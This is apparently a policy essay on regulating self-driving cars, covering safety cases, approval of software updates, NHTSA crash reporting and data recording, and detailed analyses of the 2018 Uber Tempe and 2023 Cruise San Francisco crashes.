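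A reviewer might first ask whom the safety claim leaves out, because a low average risk across a city can hide a high risk in one district. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and poor neighbourhood.

A safety case may also skip a step in its argument. One robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus although its sensors had detected the rear half, because its software was tracking the front half and ignoring the rest. A safety case that inferred safe braking from good detection would have missed this fault. Stationary robotaxis have also blocked fire crews on their way to emergencies, yet many safety cases assume that a car in difficulty is safe once it stops.

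Arguments that rely on backup systems need particular care, because a system and its backup can fail for the same reason. Suppose a car's cameras and its lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But suppose heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time, makes each of them miss one pedestrian in 20. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, both will miss one in 400 in the rain, or about one in 40,000 over all weather. A company that assumed unrelated failures would understate the car's failure rate by a factor of 25, even if it had each sensor's overall miss rate right.

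Finally, the reviewer has to check that the evidence is genuine and relevant, including whether the company tested the software version and onboard computer it plans to deploy. Checking a random sample of test records can help. If 1% of the records are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but the reviewer needs access to the raw records. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department decided to ask for a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and very long. The department can request more information and should probably do so routinely.

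### Reaction times as evidence

Approval rules already contain limits that depend on reaction time. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in ahead if the time to collision is longer than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed, in metres per second, at which the car is closing on the other vehicle. The first term is the distance the car needs to lose that speed, braking at 6 metres per second squared, divided by v. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second (27 mph), the limit is 1.35 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the car has about 1.1 seconds in all to notice the movement and brake hard.

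The January draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 14 topics for the safety case. One requires the company to report the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote staff who advise it, and how it tested that the car can cope with that delay. The list has no such entry for the delay between the car's own sensors and its brakes, which matters far more to a pedestrian stepping into the road. The company must also report hard-braking events from the previous year's testing, so the DMV may learn how often a car brakes hard but not how quickly it reacts.

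The trade-off profile described earlier would fill this gap. In the robotaxi example, it would support the steps about detecting pedestrians and braking promptly. It would also be useful after approval. Under UL 4600, companies choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a safety case still hold on the road. If a company assumes in its safety case that 99.9% of reactions take less than half a second, and fleet records show that only 99% do, its argument has failed even if nobody has been hurt. This is perhaps the most practical use for the tools that Cooper and colleagues want, because the regulator can hold each company to the figure in its own safety case instead of choosing one limit for every manufacturer.

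### Approving software that keeps changing

Driving software may change every few weeks, so a regulator has to decide which updates need a new review. The EU relies heavily on the manufacturer's own assessment. The manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, apply to extend the approval.

California lists seven changes that require new approval, including a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model or different operating hours. Software updates as such are not on the list. A company that wants to run its robotaxis for one more hour each night must submit an updated safety case and test for another 25,000 miles, but one that replaces its pedestrian detector may not have to apply. The list is suited to controlling where and when the cars drive, but it does not reliably identify which changes are dangerous.

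The FDA has a more promising method for medical software, which also changes often. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the tests must show, and what new risks might arise. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need another review.

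A plan for a robotaxi might let the company retrain its pedestrian detector as long as reaction times, missed pedestrians and needless stops all stayed within set limits in every kind of weather. Adding snow to the operational design domain would need a fresh review. The limits should be set relative to the version the regulator originally approved. If each update could instead be 2% worse than the one before, 20 updates could make the car 49% worse without breaking the rule.

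The comparison with medicine is limited because a new version of a driving model may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to include in the change control plan. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans has one task, and its makers can test each new version on the same set of scans. Change control plans seem well suited to frequent small updates but not to replacing the whole model.

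### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and the agency had delegated much of this work to Boeing. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

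In its safety analysis, Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an MCAS fault within about four seconds. A House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. A reviewer who had asked for measured reaction times, including the slowest, would have had good reason to reject the assumption.

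After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened less than five months after the first. An agency that has approved a product may find it hard to accept that it made a mistake, which is a good reason for a separate agency to investigate accidents, as the NTSB does in the United States. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

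Approval of automated cars could fail in the same way. An EU manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to and usually pays the testing company that checks its vehicle, so both the authority and the testing company have some reason not to be too strict. Still, the MAX is weak evidence against approval in general, since US airlines built an excellent safety record under the same system, helped by pilot training and thorough accident investigations. It is stronger evidence that the reviewer needs to see the final version and the unfavourable test results.

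### Delay and the regulator's competence

The main objection to approval is that it delays cars that would save lives, and Europe's record supports it. The EU is more than two years behind its own target for lifting the cap, and Britain will have taken about three years to put its Act into full effect. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. If other companies' cars are nearly as safe, keeping them off European roads is causing avoidable injuries.

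But most of that delay came from writing the rules rather than reviewing cars. Writing a US standard can take just as long, as the one for automatic emergency braking did. Waymo has built a large commercial service in California, where it needs permits, so requiring approval doesn't have to keep good systems off the road. The objection is strongest against a fixed cap on numbers, which restricts a car with an excellent record as tightly as a new one. The staged release suggested earlier would avoid much of the harm.

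Critics also doubt that officials can judge software this complicated. NHTSA has lost many of its staff, and state motor vehicle departments probably employ few experts in machine learning. But reviewers don't need to be able to build the car, because the manufacturer has to make the case that it is safe, and finding a gap in that case takes far fewer people than writing it. Agencies can also hire outside experts, as California plans to, though many of them will have worked for the industry or hope to. A small agency could probably review a few companies' cases well, but not every update from all of them.

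Approval may also weaken lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's most thorough form of approval protects medical device makers from many claims under state law. A country that wanted both approval and liability for automated cars would need to state clearly that approval does not protect manufacturers from such claims. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, similarly warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the UN rules as "definitive validation" of the technology.

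### Safety cases in Congress

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act covers automated vehicles generally and would not make companies wait for approval. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, one of its original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

The BUILD America 250 Act would cover automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes only that committee vote, despite its title.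 The full House had not yet considered the bill in mid-June. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The SELF DRIVE Act could reduce review in California because it would limit the states' power to regulate automated vehicles. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected to its "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". If the bill overrode California's permits, companies would have to prepare a safety case but would no longer need the state to accept one.

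## Obtaining crash reports and vehicle records

Any car may go on the road with undiscovered faults, whether a government approved it or its manufacturer certified it. Suppose a robotaxi brakes too late and knocks down a cyclist in Phoenix. NHTSA can act on the fault only if it hears about the crash, learns enough to connect it with similar ones and obtains a record of what the car detected and when.

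### Complaints, claims and news reports

Owners can report a problem to NHTSA on a form called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, and anyone who sees an automated vehicle do something dangerous can report it too. Complaints are useful for finding faults that one person experiences repeatedly, such as a car that brakes for the same bridge every morning. They are less useful for robotaxis, because someone who rides in one once can't tell a rare mistake from a regular one.

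NHTSA also follows the news and reads police reports. Neither source depends on the manufacturer's cooperation, but reporters mostly cover the worst crashes, and a police officer at the scene may not be able to tell whether software was driving.

The TREAD Act of 2000 led to another source, early-warning reports. Congress passed the Act after failures of Firestone tyres, many on Ford Explorers, had killed more than 200 people. Manufacturers now regularly send NHTSA data such as claims about deaths and injuries, and a pattern in the claims may reveal a defect before the manufacturer admits to one.

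NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes large gaps in this system for automated driving. Reports arrive only once a quarter, so NHTSA might not learn of a January crash until the spring. A manufacturer need not report a death until somebody claims that a defect was involved. The reports don't identify vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, and a company that operates robotaxis without making them may not have to report at all.

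### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to fill these gaps. It applies only to companies the agency names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. The Order covers crashes where a system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company can't leave a crash out just because the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

The Order has changed a good deal. The table compares NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which kept the original reporting criteria, with the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A vulnerable road user is anyone not riding in a vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

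| | 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away or any involvement of a vulnerable road user | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user struck; tow-away only for automated vehicles |
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Other crashes of automated vehicles | All, in a monthly report | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
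| Month without a crash | The company must confirm that it has nothing to report | No report |
| Fields a company may claim are confidential | System version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative | The same three |
| Maximum penalty | $22,992 per violation per day, up to $115 million for a related series | $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139 million |

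The report form has fields for the vehicle's make and model, the road and its surface, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving beforehand, the damage, the worst injury and whether the police investigated. The company also writes a short account of the crash.

Two of the Order's definitions are deliberately broad. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it swerves and makes another car hit a wall. A company must report once it hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, so it can't delay the report by saying it is still checking the facts.

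NHTSA replaced the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. It also found that most companies contacted it straight away about noteworthy crashes. On January 23, 2026, for example, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report on January 28, when NHTSA also opened an investigation. The longer deadline did no obvious harm in this case, but only because Waymo had contacted the agency voluntarily.

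The $1,000 threshold is more worrying. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries. The company would have had to report this in 2021 but no longer has to, because the robotaxi neither hit anything nor crashed alone. If the robotaxi brakes too late and causes the same $800 of damage to the car in front, the company still has to report it. NHTSA therefore hears more about late braking than about needless braking, even though a manufacturer can reduce one by increasing the other.

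NHTSA defends the threshold in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It wanted to filter out the many cases in which another driver hits a stationary automated vehicle, and its experience with thousands of reports suggests that minor bumps rarely help an investigation. Even if single reports rarely help, minor rear-end collisions are much more common than injuries, so a monthly count alone could reveal a rise caused by an update that made the cars brake too readily.

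The current Order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to leave it unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years, because the last approval dated from March 2023. Without a valid approval number, nobody has to answer a federal request of this kind. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle administrators, supported the extension, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting "essential".

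NHTSA also plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* already described a November target for the proposal when the Order was still due to expire in April 2026, but no proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026. A permanent rule would be harder to abandon because, under the State Farm decision, the agency would have to justify withdrawing it.

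### How the maker with more reports can have the safer cars

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, or 26 a day, and publishes most of their contents. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, gives several reasons why ranking manufacturers by number of crashes would be misleading.

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. They also differ in how many of their vehicles' crashes they learn about. A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash within moments, because its cars have many sensors and a constant data connection. But most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. Some of these cars send data to the manufacturer after a crash, but the makers of others may never learn of the crash unless the owner complains.

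An example with invented figures for two makers of driver assistance shows how much this can matter.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 90 | 30 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 20 million |
| Reports per million miles | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Share of its crashes the maker learns about | 90% | 50% |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 60 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1 | 3 |

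Maker A files three times as many reports as Maker B, but its cars crash a third as often per mile. Dividing the number of reports by mileage ranks the two makers correctly but understates the difference, because Maker B's reports leave out half of its crashes.

Uneven detection also gives manufacturers a reason not to improve their cars' data connections. The Order requires a company to report what it learns but not to look for more, so a manufacturer that fits better connections will have more crashes to report and may look worse in public. Requiring every car with driver assistance to record whether the system was on, and to send a message when an airbag deploys, would remove much of this incentive.

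Duplicate reports also distort the totals. Until 2025, a robotaxi's manufacturer, software developer and operator might each report the same crash. NHTSA gives matching reports a shared incident number, but the match can fail if the vehicle's identification number is missing or mistyped. The 2025 changes removed most duplicates but also made trends harder to follow. If reports about driver assistance fell after June 2025, one reason could be that a tow-away no longer makes a crash reportable for those vehicles.

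NHTSA sees the complete reports, so redactions mainly hinder outsiders. A company may claim that three fields are confidential, and these are among the most useful. If five cars hit cyclists, a faulty update might be the cause, but a researcher can't check that without the software version or the narrative. The public files also omit the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

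State officials and others have asked NHTSA to collect more data, including mileage and near misses. NHTSA refused because the Order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and because the agency can ask for mileage once it investigates. This reasoning has some merit, since a cluster of similar crashes deserves attention whatever the mileage. For example, ten reports of robotaxis hitting cyclists from behind at dusk would justify investigating even a very large fleet.

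But reporting mileage would take little time. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report automated vehicle crashes. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage report, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report, they would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the 19,208 hours the Order now takes. That is far less than the roughly 12,000 hours the agency believes it has saved since the previous version. Near misses would be harder to report because companies would first have to agree on what counts as one.

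### Recording enough to replay a decision

A crash report might show that a robotaxi hit a cyclist at 20 mph, but the form has no field for when the car detected the cyclist or began to brake. Investigators have to get those times from the vehicle's records. Ideally, they can replay the crash by feeding the recorded sensor data into the same software and checking that it makes the same decision. They can then change one thing at a time, such as having the software detect the cyclist 0.3 seconds earlier.

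| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Whether the cyclist was visible to the car, and from when |
| Each object's estimated type, position and future path | How the software classified the cyclist, and when that changed |
| Timestamps | Where the delay arose |
| Software version, map and settings | Which program to replay, and which other cars may have the fault |
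| Steering and braking, both commanded and actual | Whether the command was wrong or late, or the brakes were slow to respond |
| Messages to and from remote staff | Whether their advice, or the wait for it, contributed |

The timestamps are particularly important because without good ones, the tools that Cooper and Levy propose could not distinguish a bug from unavoidable uncertainty. Two robotaxis might each take 0.9 seconds to brake for a cyclist. In one, the software receives the image promptly but classifies the cyclist as a shadow for half a second. In the other, the image waits half a second because the computer is overloaded. The crashes would look identical to a bystander, but the first car needs a better detector or a lower threshold for braking, and the second needs a faster computer or a lighter workload.

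Those timestamps come from several computers in the car, whose clocks must be synchronised. If the camera's clock runs 100 milliseconds ahead of the brakes' clock, a delay of 0.5 seconds will appear to be 0.4 seconds. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car would hit the person at 11 mph with the longer delay but stop in time with the shorter one.

Raw sensor data alone may not be enough to replay a crash. Programs on a busy computer can run in a slightly different order each time, so the software might brake promptly in the laboratory even though it braked late on the road. Investigators then need the intermediate results from the crash, such as the object classifications, to find where the two runs diverged.

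### Crash recorders and the UN rules

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, a small memory, usually in the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules do not require a recorder, but they specify what it must record if the manufacturer fits one. Under the long-standing rule, it must record speed, accelerator position and brake status (on or off) twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. NHTSA decided in December 2024 to require 20 seconds of pre-crash data, with ten readings a second, for later vehicles.

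These recorders were designed for crashes between cars with human drivers. With two readings a second, an investigator can't tell whether a car took 0.4 or 0.8 seconds to brake. Ten readings a second show the timing much better, but they still don't show what the software detected.

A crash with a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder. The US rule requires it to save data if an airbag deploys or if the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 150 milliseconds. When a two-tonne robotaxi hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 25 mph, the impact slows the car by less than 1 mph. Hard braking might slow it by another 2 mph in that time, so the total would be well below the threshold.

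UN Regulation 157, the motorway lane-keeping rule, also requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. It records when the driving system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, detected a collision or had a serious failure. Each entry includes the date, time and software version.

The UN record is very useful for establishing whether the driver or the software was in control, which can be the main dispute after a crash in a Level 3 car. It is much less useful for a robotaxi, where the software is already known to have been driving. Its times are given only to the second and may be off by as much as a second, so it can't be used to measure a reaction time. Data from both devices would show an investigator who was driving and how fast the car was going, but not why it failed to brake.

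### The computing cost of a record

Cooper and Levy argue for comprehensive monitoring and recording, but they recognise that logging uses computing time. The speed-accuracy trade-off therefore applies to logging too. Suppose a car's perception software has 100 milliseconds for each cycle and normally needs 95. If logging adds 8 milliseconds, the software will miss its deadline. At 40 mph, the car travels 1.8 metres during a lost cycle. The manufacturer could avoid this by logging less, switching to a faster but less accurate detector, or fitting a separate processor for the log.

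A separate processor is probably the best choice for a robotaxi, which already carries expensive equipment, so the conflict is partly a matter of money. But a manufacturer that decides for itself has reason to record little, because recording less saves money and makes fault harder to prove. Investigators cannot recover data that the car never saved, so a regulator has to set a minimum recording standard before deployment.

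That standard should also require the company to leave logging turned on during safety tests. Otherwise the company could measure the car's reaction times with logging off, then sell cars that react more slowly because logging is on.

A car can't store all the data it produces. Ten cameras, each recording 30 two-megapixel frames a second at 1.5 bytes per pixel, produce 900 megabytes a second, or about 3.2 terabytes an hour before compression. A list of 200 nearby objects, at 100 bytes each and updated ten times a second, takes only 0.7 gigabytes an hour. Engineers have three main ways to limit how much data a car stores.

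One method is sampling, in which the car saves, for example, one randomly chosen minute in every 100. If a fleet drives a million miles a week, this gives about 10,000 miles of recordings, enough for a fair estimate of how often the cars brake needlessly. But the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any particular crash.

A ring buffer is memory that continually overwrites its oldest contents. A 54-gigabyte buffer would always hold the last minute of data from the ten cameras, including the moments before any crash. The buffer would overwrite that data within a minute unless the car received a signal to save it.

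With triggered capture, the car saves the buffer when it detects a collision, brakes hard, misses a deadline or calls for remote help. But the trigger usually depends on the same sensors and software that may have failed. A car that never detects a cyclist, and only brushes against the bicycle, may save nothing. By the time the cyclist complains two days later, the car will have overwritten the images.

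A sensible standard would combine these methods. The car could keep full sensor data for the last minute and save it after any trigger, while storing the much smaller object list for 30 days. For a car that drives ten hours a day, the list would take up about 216 gigabytes, an affordable amount. The list would show whether the car had detected anything beside it at the time the cyclist says it hit the bicycle. A random sample would help reveal the kinds of event the triggers miss. The standard would also need privacy rules, because the cameras film everyone they pass.

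Recording must also continue after the first impact, until the car has come to a final stop and anyone it hit is clear of it. The most important case so far under the Standing General Order depended on what a robotaxi did in the seconds after the first impact.

### The Cruise penalty

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had to report the crash under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which had taken effect that May. Cruise's early reports left out the dragging, although the company had video of it.

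In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, submit a plan to improve its reporting and accept closer supervision for at least two years. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

The case shows that NHTSA will penalise a company for omitting an important fact from a crash report, even if the report was on time. But the $1.5 million fine was small. At today's maximum rate, a single violation would reach that amount in 54 days, and the fine is about 1% of the maximum for a related series of violations. Cruise was losing more than $2 billion a year, so the fine was less than one day's losses. California's response hurt the company far more. Three weeks after the crash, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which a state without a permit system could not have done. General Motors stopped funding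 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

It is also unclear how often companies leave facts out of crash reports without anyone noticing. The Cruise crash in the middle of a large city drew close attention from the press and state regulators, who could compare the company's account with the video. An incomplete report about a minor injury on a quiet road would probably not attract such attention.

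In 2026 NHTSA rejected suggestions that an independent party verify the reports, saying this would delay important information and that it already checks them against police reports, news coverage and complaints. Random audits after filing would avoid the delay. If a company left something important out of 10% of its reports, an auditor who compared 30 randomly chosen reports with the cars' own recordings would have a 96% chance of catching at least one omission. The company would have to keep the recordings until the audit was over.

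## Finding what caused a crash

Investigators can use a car's recordings to work out why it crashed. They first build a timeline, then replay the recordings to see how the software interpreted each moment. Next, they look for points at which a different decision would have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Finally, they trace each wrong decision to its source.

A self-driving car may crash because of an error in perception (identifying what is around the car), prediction (estimating where those things will move) or planning (selecting what the car does). A good decision may also come too late, or a part may break. The person supervising the car or the company that decided how to test it may also contribute to the crash. Two well-documented crashes, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, each had several causes.

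### The Tempe timeline

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators depended heavily on Uber, which supplied the data and played back the sensor recordings. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division also belonged to the group that examined the software. But investigators could check some of the data against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had recorded the car's movements separately, and the two records matched. The operator said she had been using Uber's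 tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed otherwise, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

The car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph at every moment in the table. The last column gives the steady deceleration, in metres per second squared, that would have stopped it short of the woman.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | Braking needed |
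|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | 2.0 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | 8.4 |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. Without them, it predicted either that she would stay put or that she would move along a lane with the traffic. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

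The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator at the start of this pause. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, who had looked up about a second before impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

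### When braking would have been enough

The figures in the last column come from rearranging the stopping-distance formula. A car travelling at speed v with d metres left must decelerate at v² ÷ (2d) to stop in time. The distances are estimates from the logged speeds and positions.

When the system first detected the woman, the car could have stopped with about as much braking as drivers use for a red light. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it still needed only slightly more. Police tests showed that the car could slow at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so in theory it could have stopped even if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. But brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so braking at that point would probably have been too late to avoid her.

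The NTSB gave a more cautious estimate for a human driver. It calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped the car by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection, or about 2.1 seconds before impact. The car takes roughly that long to stop from 44 mph, but while braking it travels only half the distance it would at a steady speed, so the estimate leaves a generous margin.

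Uber's software had less time to react than a human driver because its braking was limited. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Its last chance to stop therefore came about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

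Removing the one-second pause alone would not have prevented the crash. If the car had begun to brake as soon as it recognised the emergency, under the same braking limits, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. An investigator who looked only at the pause would have missed that the limit on how quickly braking could build up made the pause so harmful.

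The next table assigns the failures to their sources.

| Source | What went wrong | Would correcting it alone have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software never recognised a pedestrian | Perhaps, if it had then tracked her steadily |
| Prediction | It discarded her earlier positions and did not expect anyone to cross there | Probably |
| Planning | It would not brake hard just to soften a crash | No, but it would have hit her more slowly |
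| Timing | It waited a second after recognising the emergency | No, because of the limit on sudden braking |
| Hardware | Investigators found no fault | – |
| Human oversight | The operator was looking down towards her phone | Probably |
| Company practice | Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking, replaced two operators with one and rarely checked the videos of them | Probably, if Volvo's braking had stayed on |

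Uber switched off Volvo's braking for two technical reasons. Its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber solved both problems after the crash, so it could probably have solved them before.

### Did the sensors disagree for six seconds?

Cooper and Levy use the Tempe crash as their main example of a badly handled trade-off between speed and accuracy. In their reading, the car's sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was there. The car then did not decide what to do for "over six seconds", and it had hit her by the time the sensor data was consistent.

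The NTSB's record does not fit this description well. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and never identified her as a pedestrian. The radar made the first detection, but the NTSB attributes every later classification to the lidar. The main problem was therefore that the label kept changing, and much less that one sensor contradicted another. The car nearly always had a definite prediction rather than hesitating, and until the last second and a half every prediction implied that it could safely drive on.

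The car had plenty of time to reconcile its sensor data, but it kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. A few consecutive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. A faster computer might have helped if the car had run out of time, but this fault needed a different remedy. The lost history largely explains why the car could not make a decision, which Cooper and colleagues described as unclear.

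Cooper and Levy are right that the car had no sensible policy for acting under uncertainty. Its software changed its classification of the object at least half a dozen times in under five seconds, which was reason enough to slow down, whatever the object was. They note that there were no other cars on the road, so slowing down would have been safe.

The one-second pause is a better example for their argument than the one they chose, because Uber deliberately accepted a delay to get better information and reduce false alarms, clearly trading speed for accuracy. A regulator that had a measurement of that delay could have questioned it before anyone was hurt.

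Cooper and colleagues also doubt that even an attentive operator could have responded in time, because regaining full control takes 17 seconds on average. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB's view is more convincing because Uber told its operators to keep a foot above the brake pedal, and pressing it takes far less time than taking over all of the driving.

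### The San Francisco timeline

Shortly before the Cruise crash, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of what followed and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' published findings into a single timeline. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

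| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 before | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 before | The paths the robotaxi predicts for her and the Nissan could lead to a collision, but its software does not consider that possibility |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her |
| 2.0 before | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
| 0.78 before | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
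| 0.25 before | The software commands braking and steering |
| Impact | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good |

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

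The stopping-distance formula gives 4.8 metres for a car braking from 18.4 mph at 7 metres per second squared. The robotaxi had 6.6 metres, so it had to start braking within about 0.2 seconds to stop in time. It took 0.53 seconds just to send the braking command. A quicker reaction would have helped, but a regulator could hardly rely on every car to react within 0.2 seconds.

The task would have been much easier if the robotaxi had predicted that a person hit in the next lane might land in its own. If it had started to slow when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, braking at only about 1.3 metres per second squared would have been enough. It had the information it needed to do so. Exponent found that it had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan up to that point, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi could have slowed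 down without tracking her through the collision, which some Cruise staff called unrealistic to expect.

After the impact, the robotaxi did lack information. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Because the software classified the crash as a side impact, the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of her. One side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

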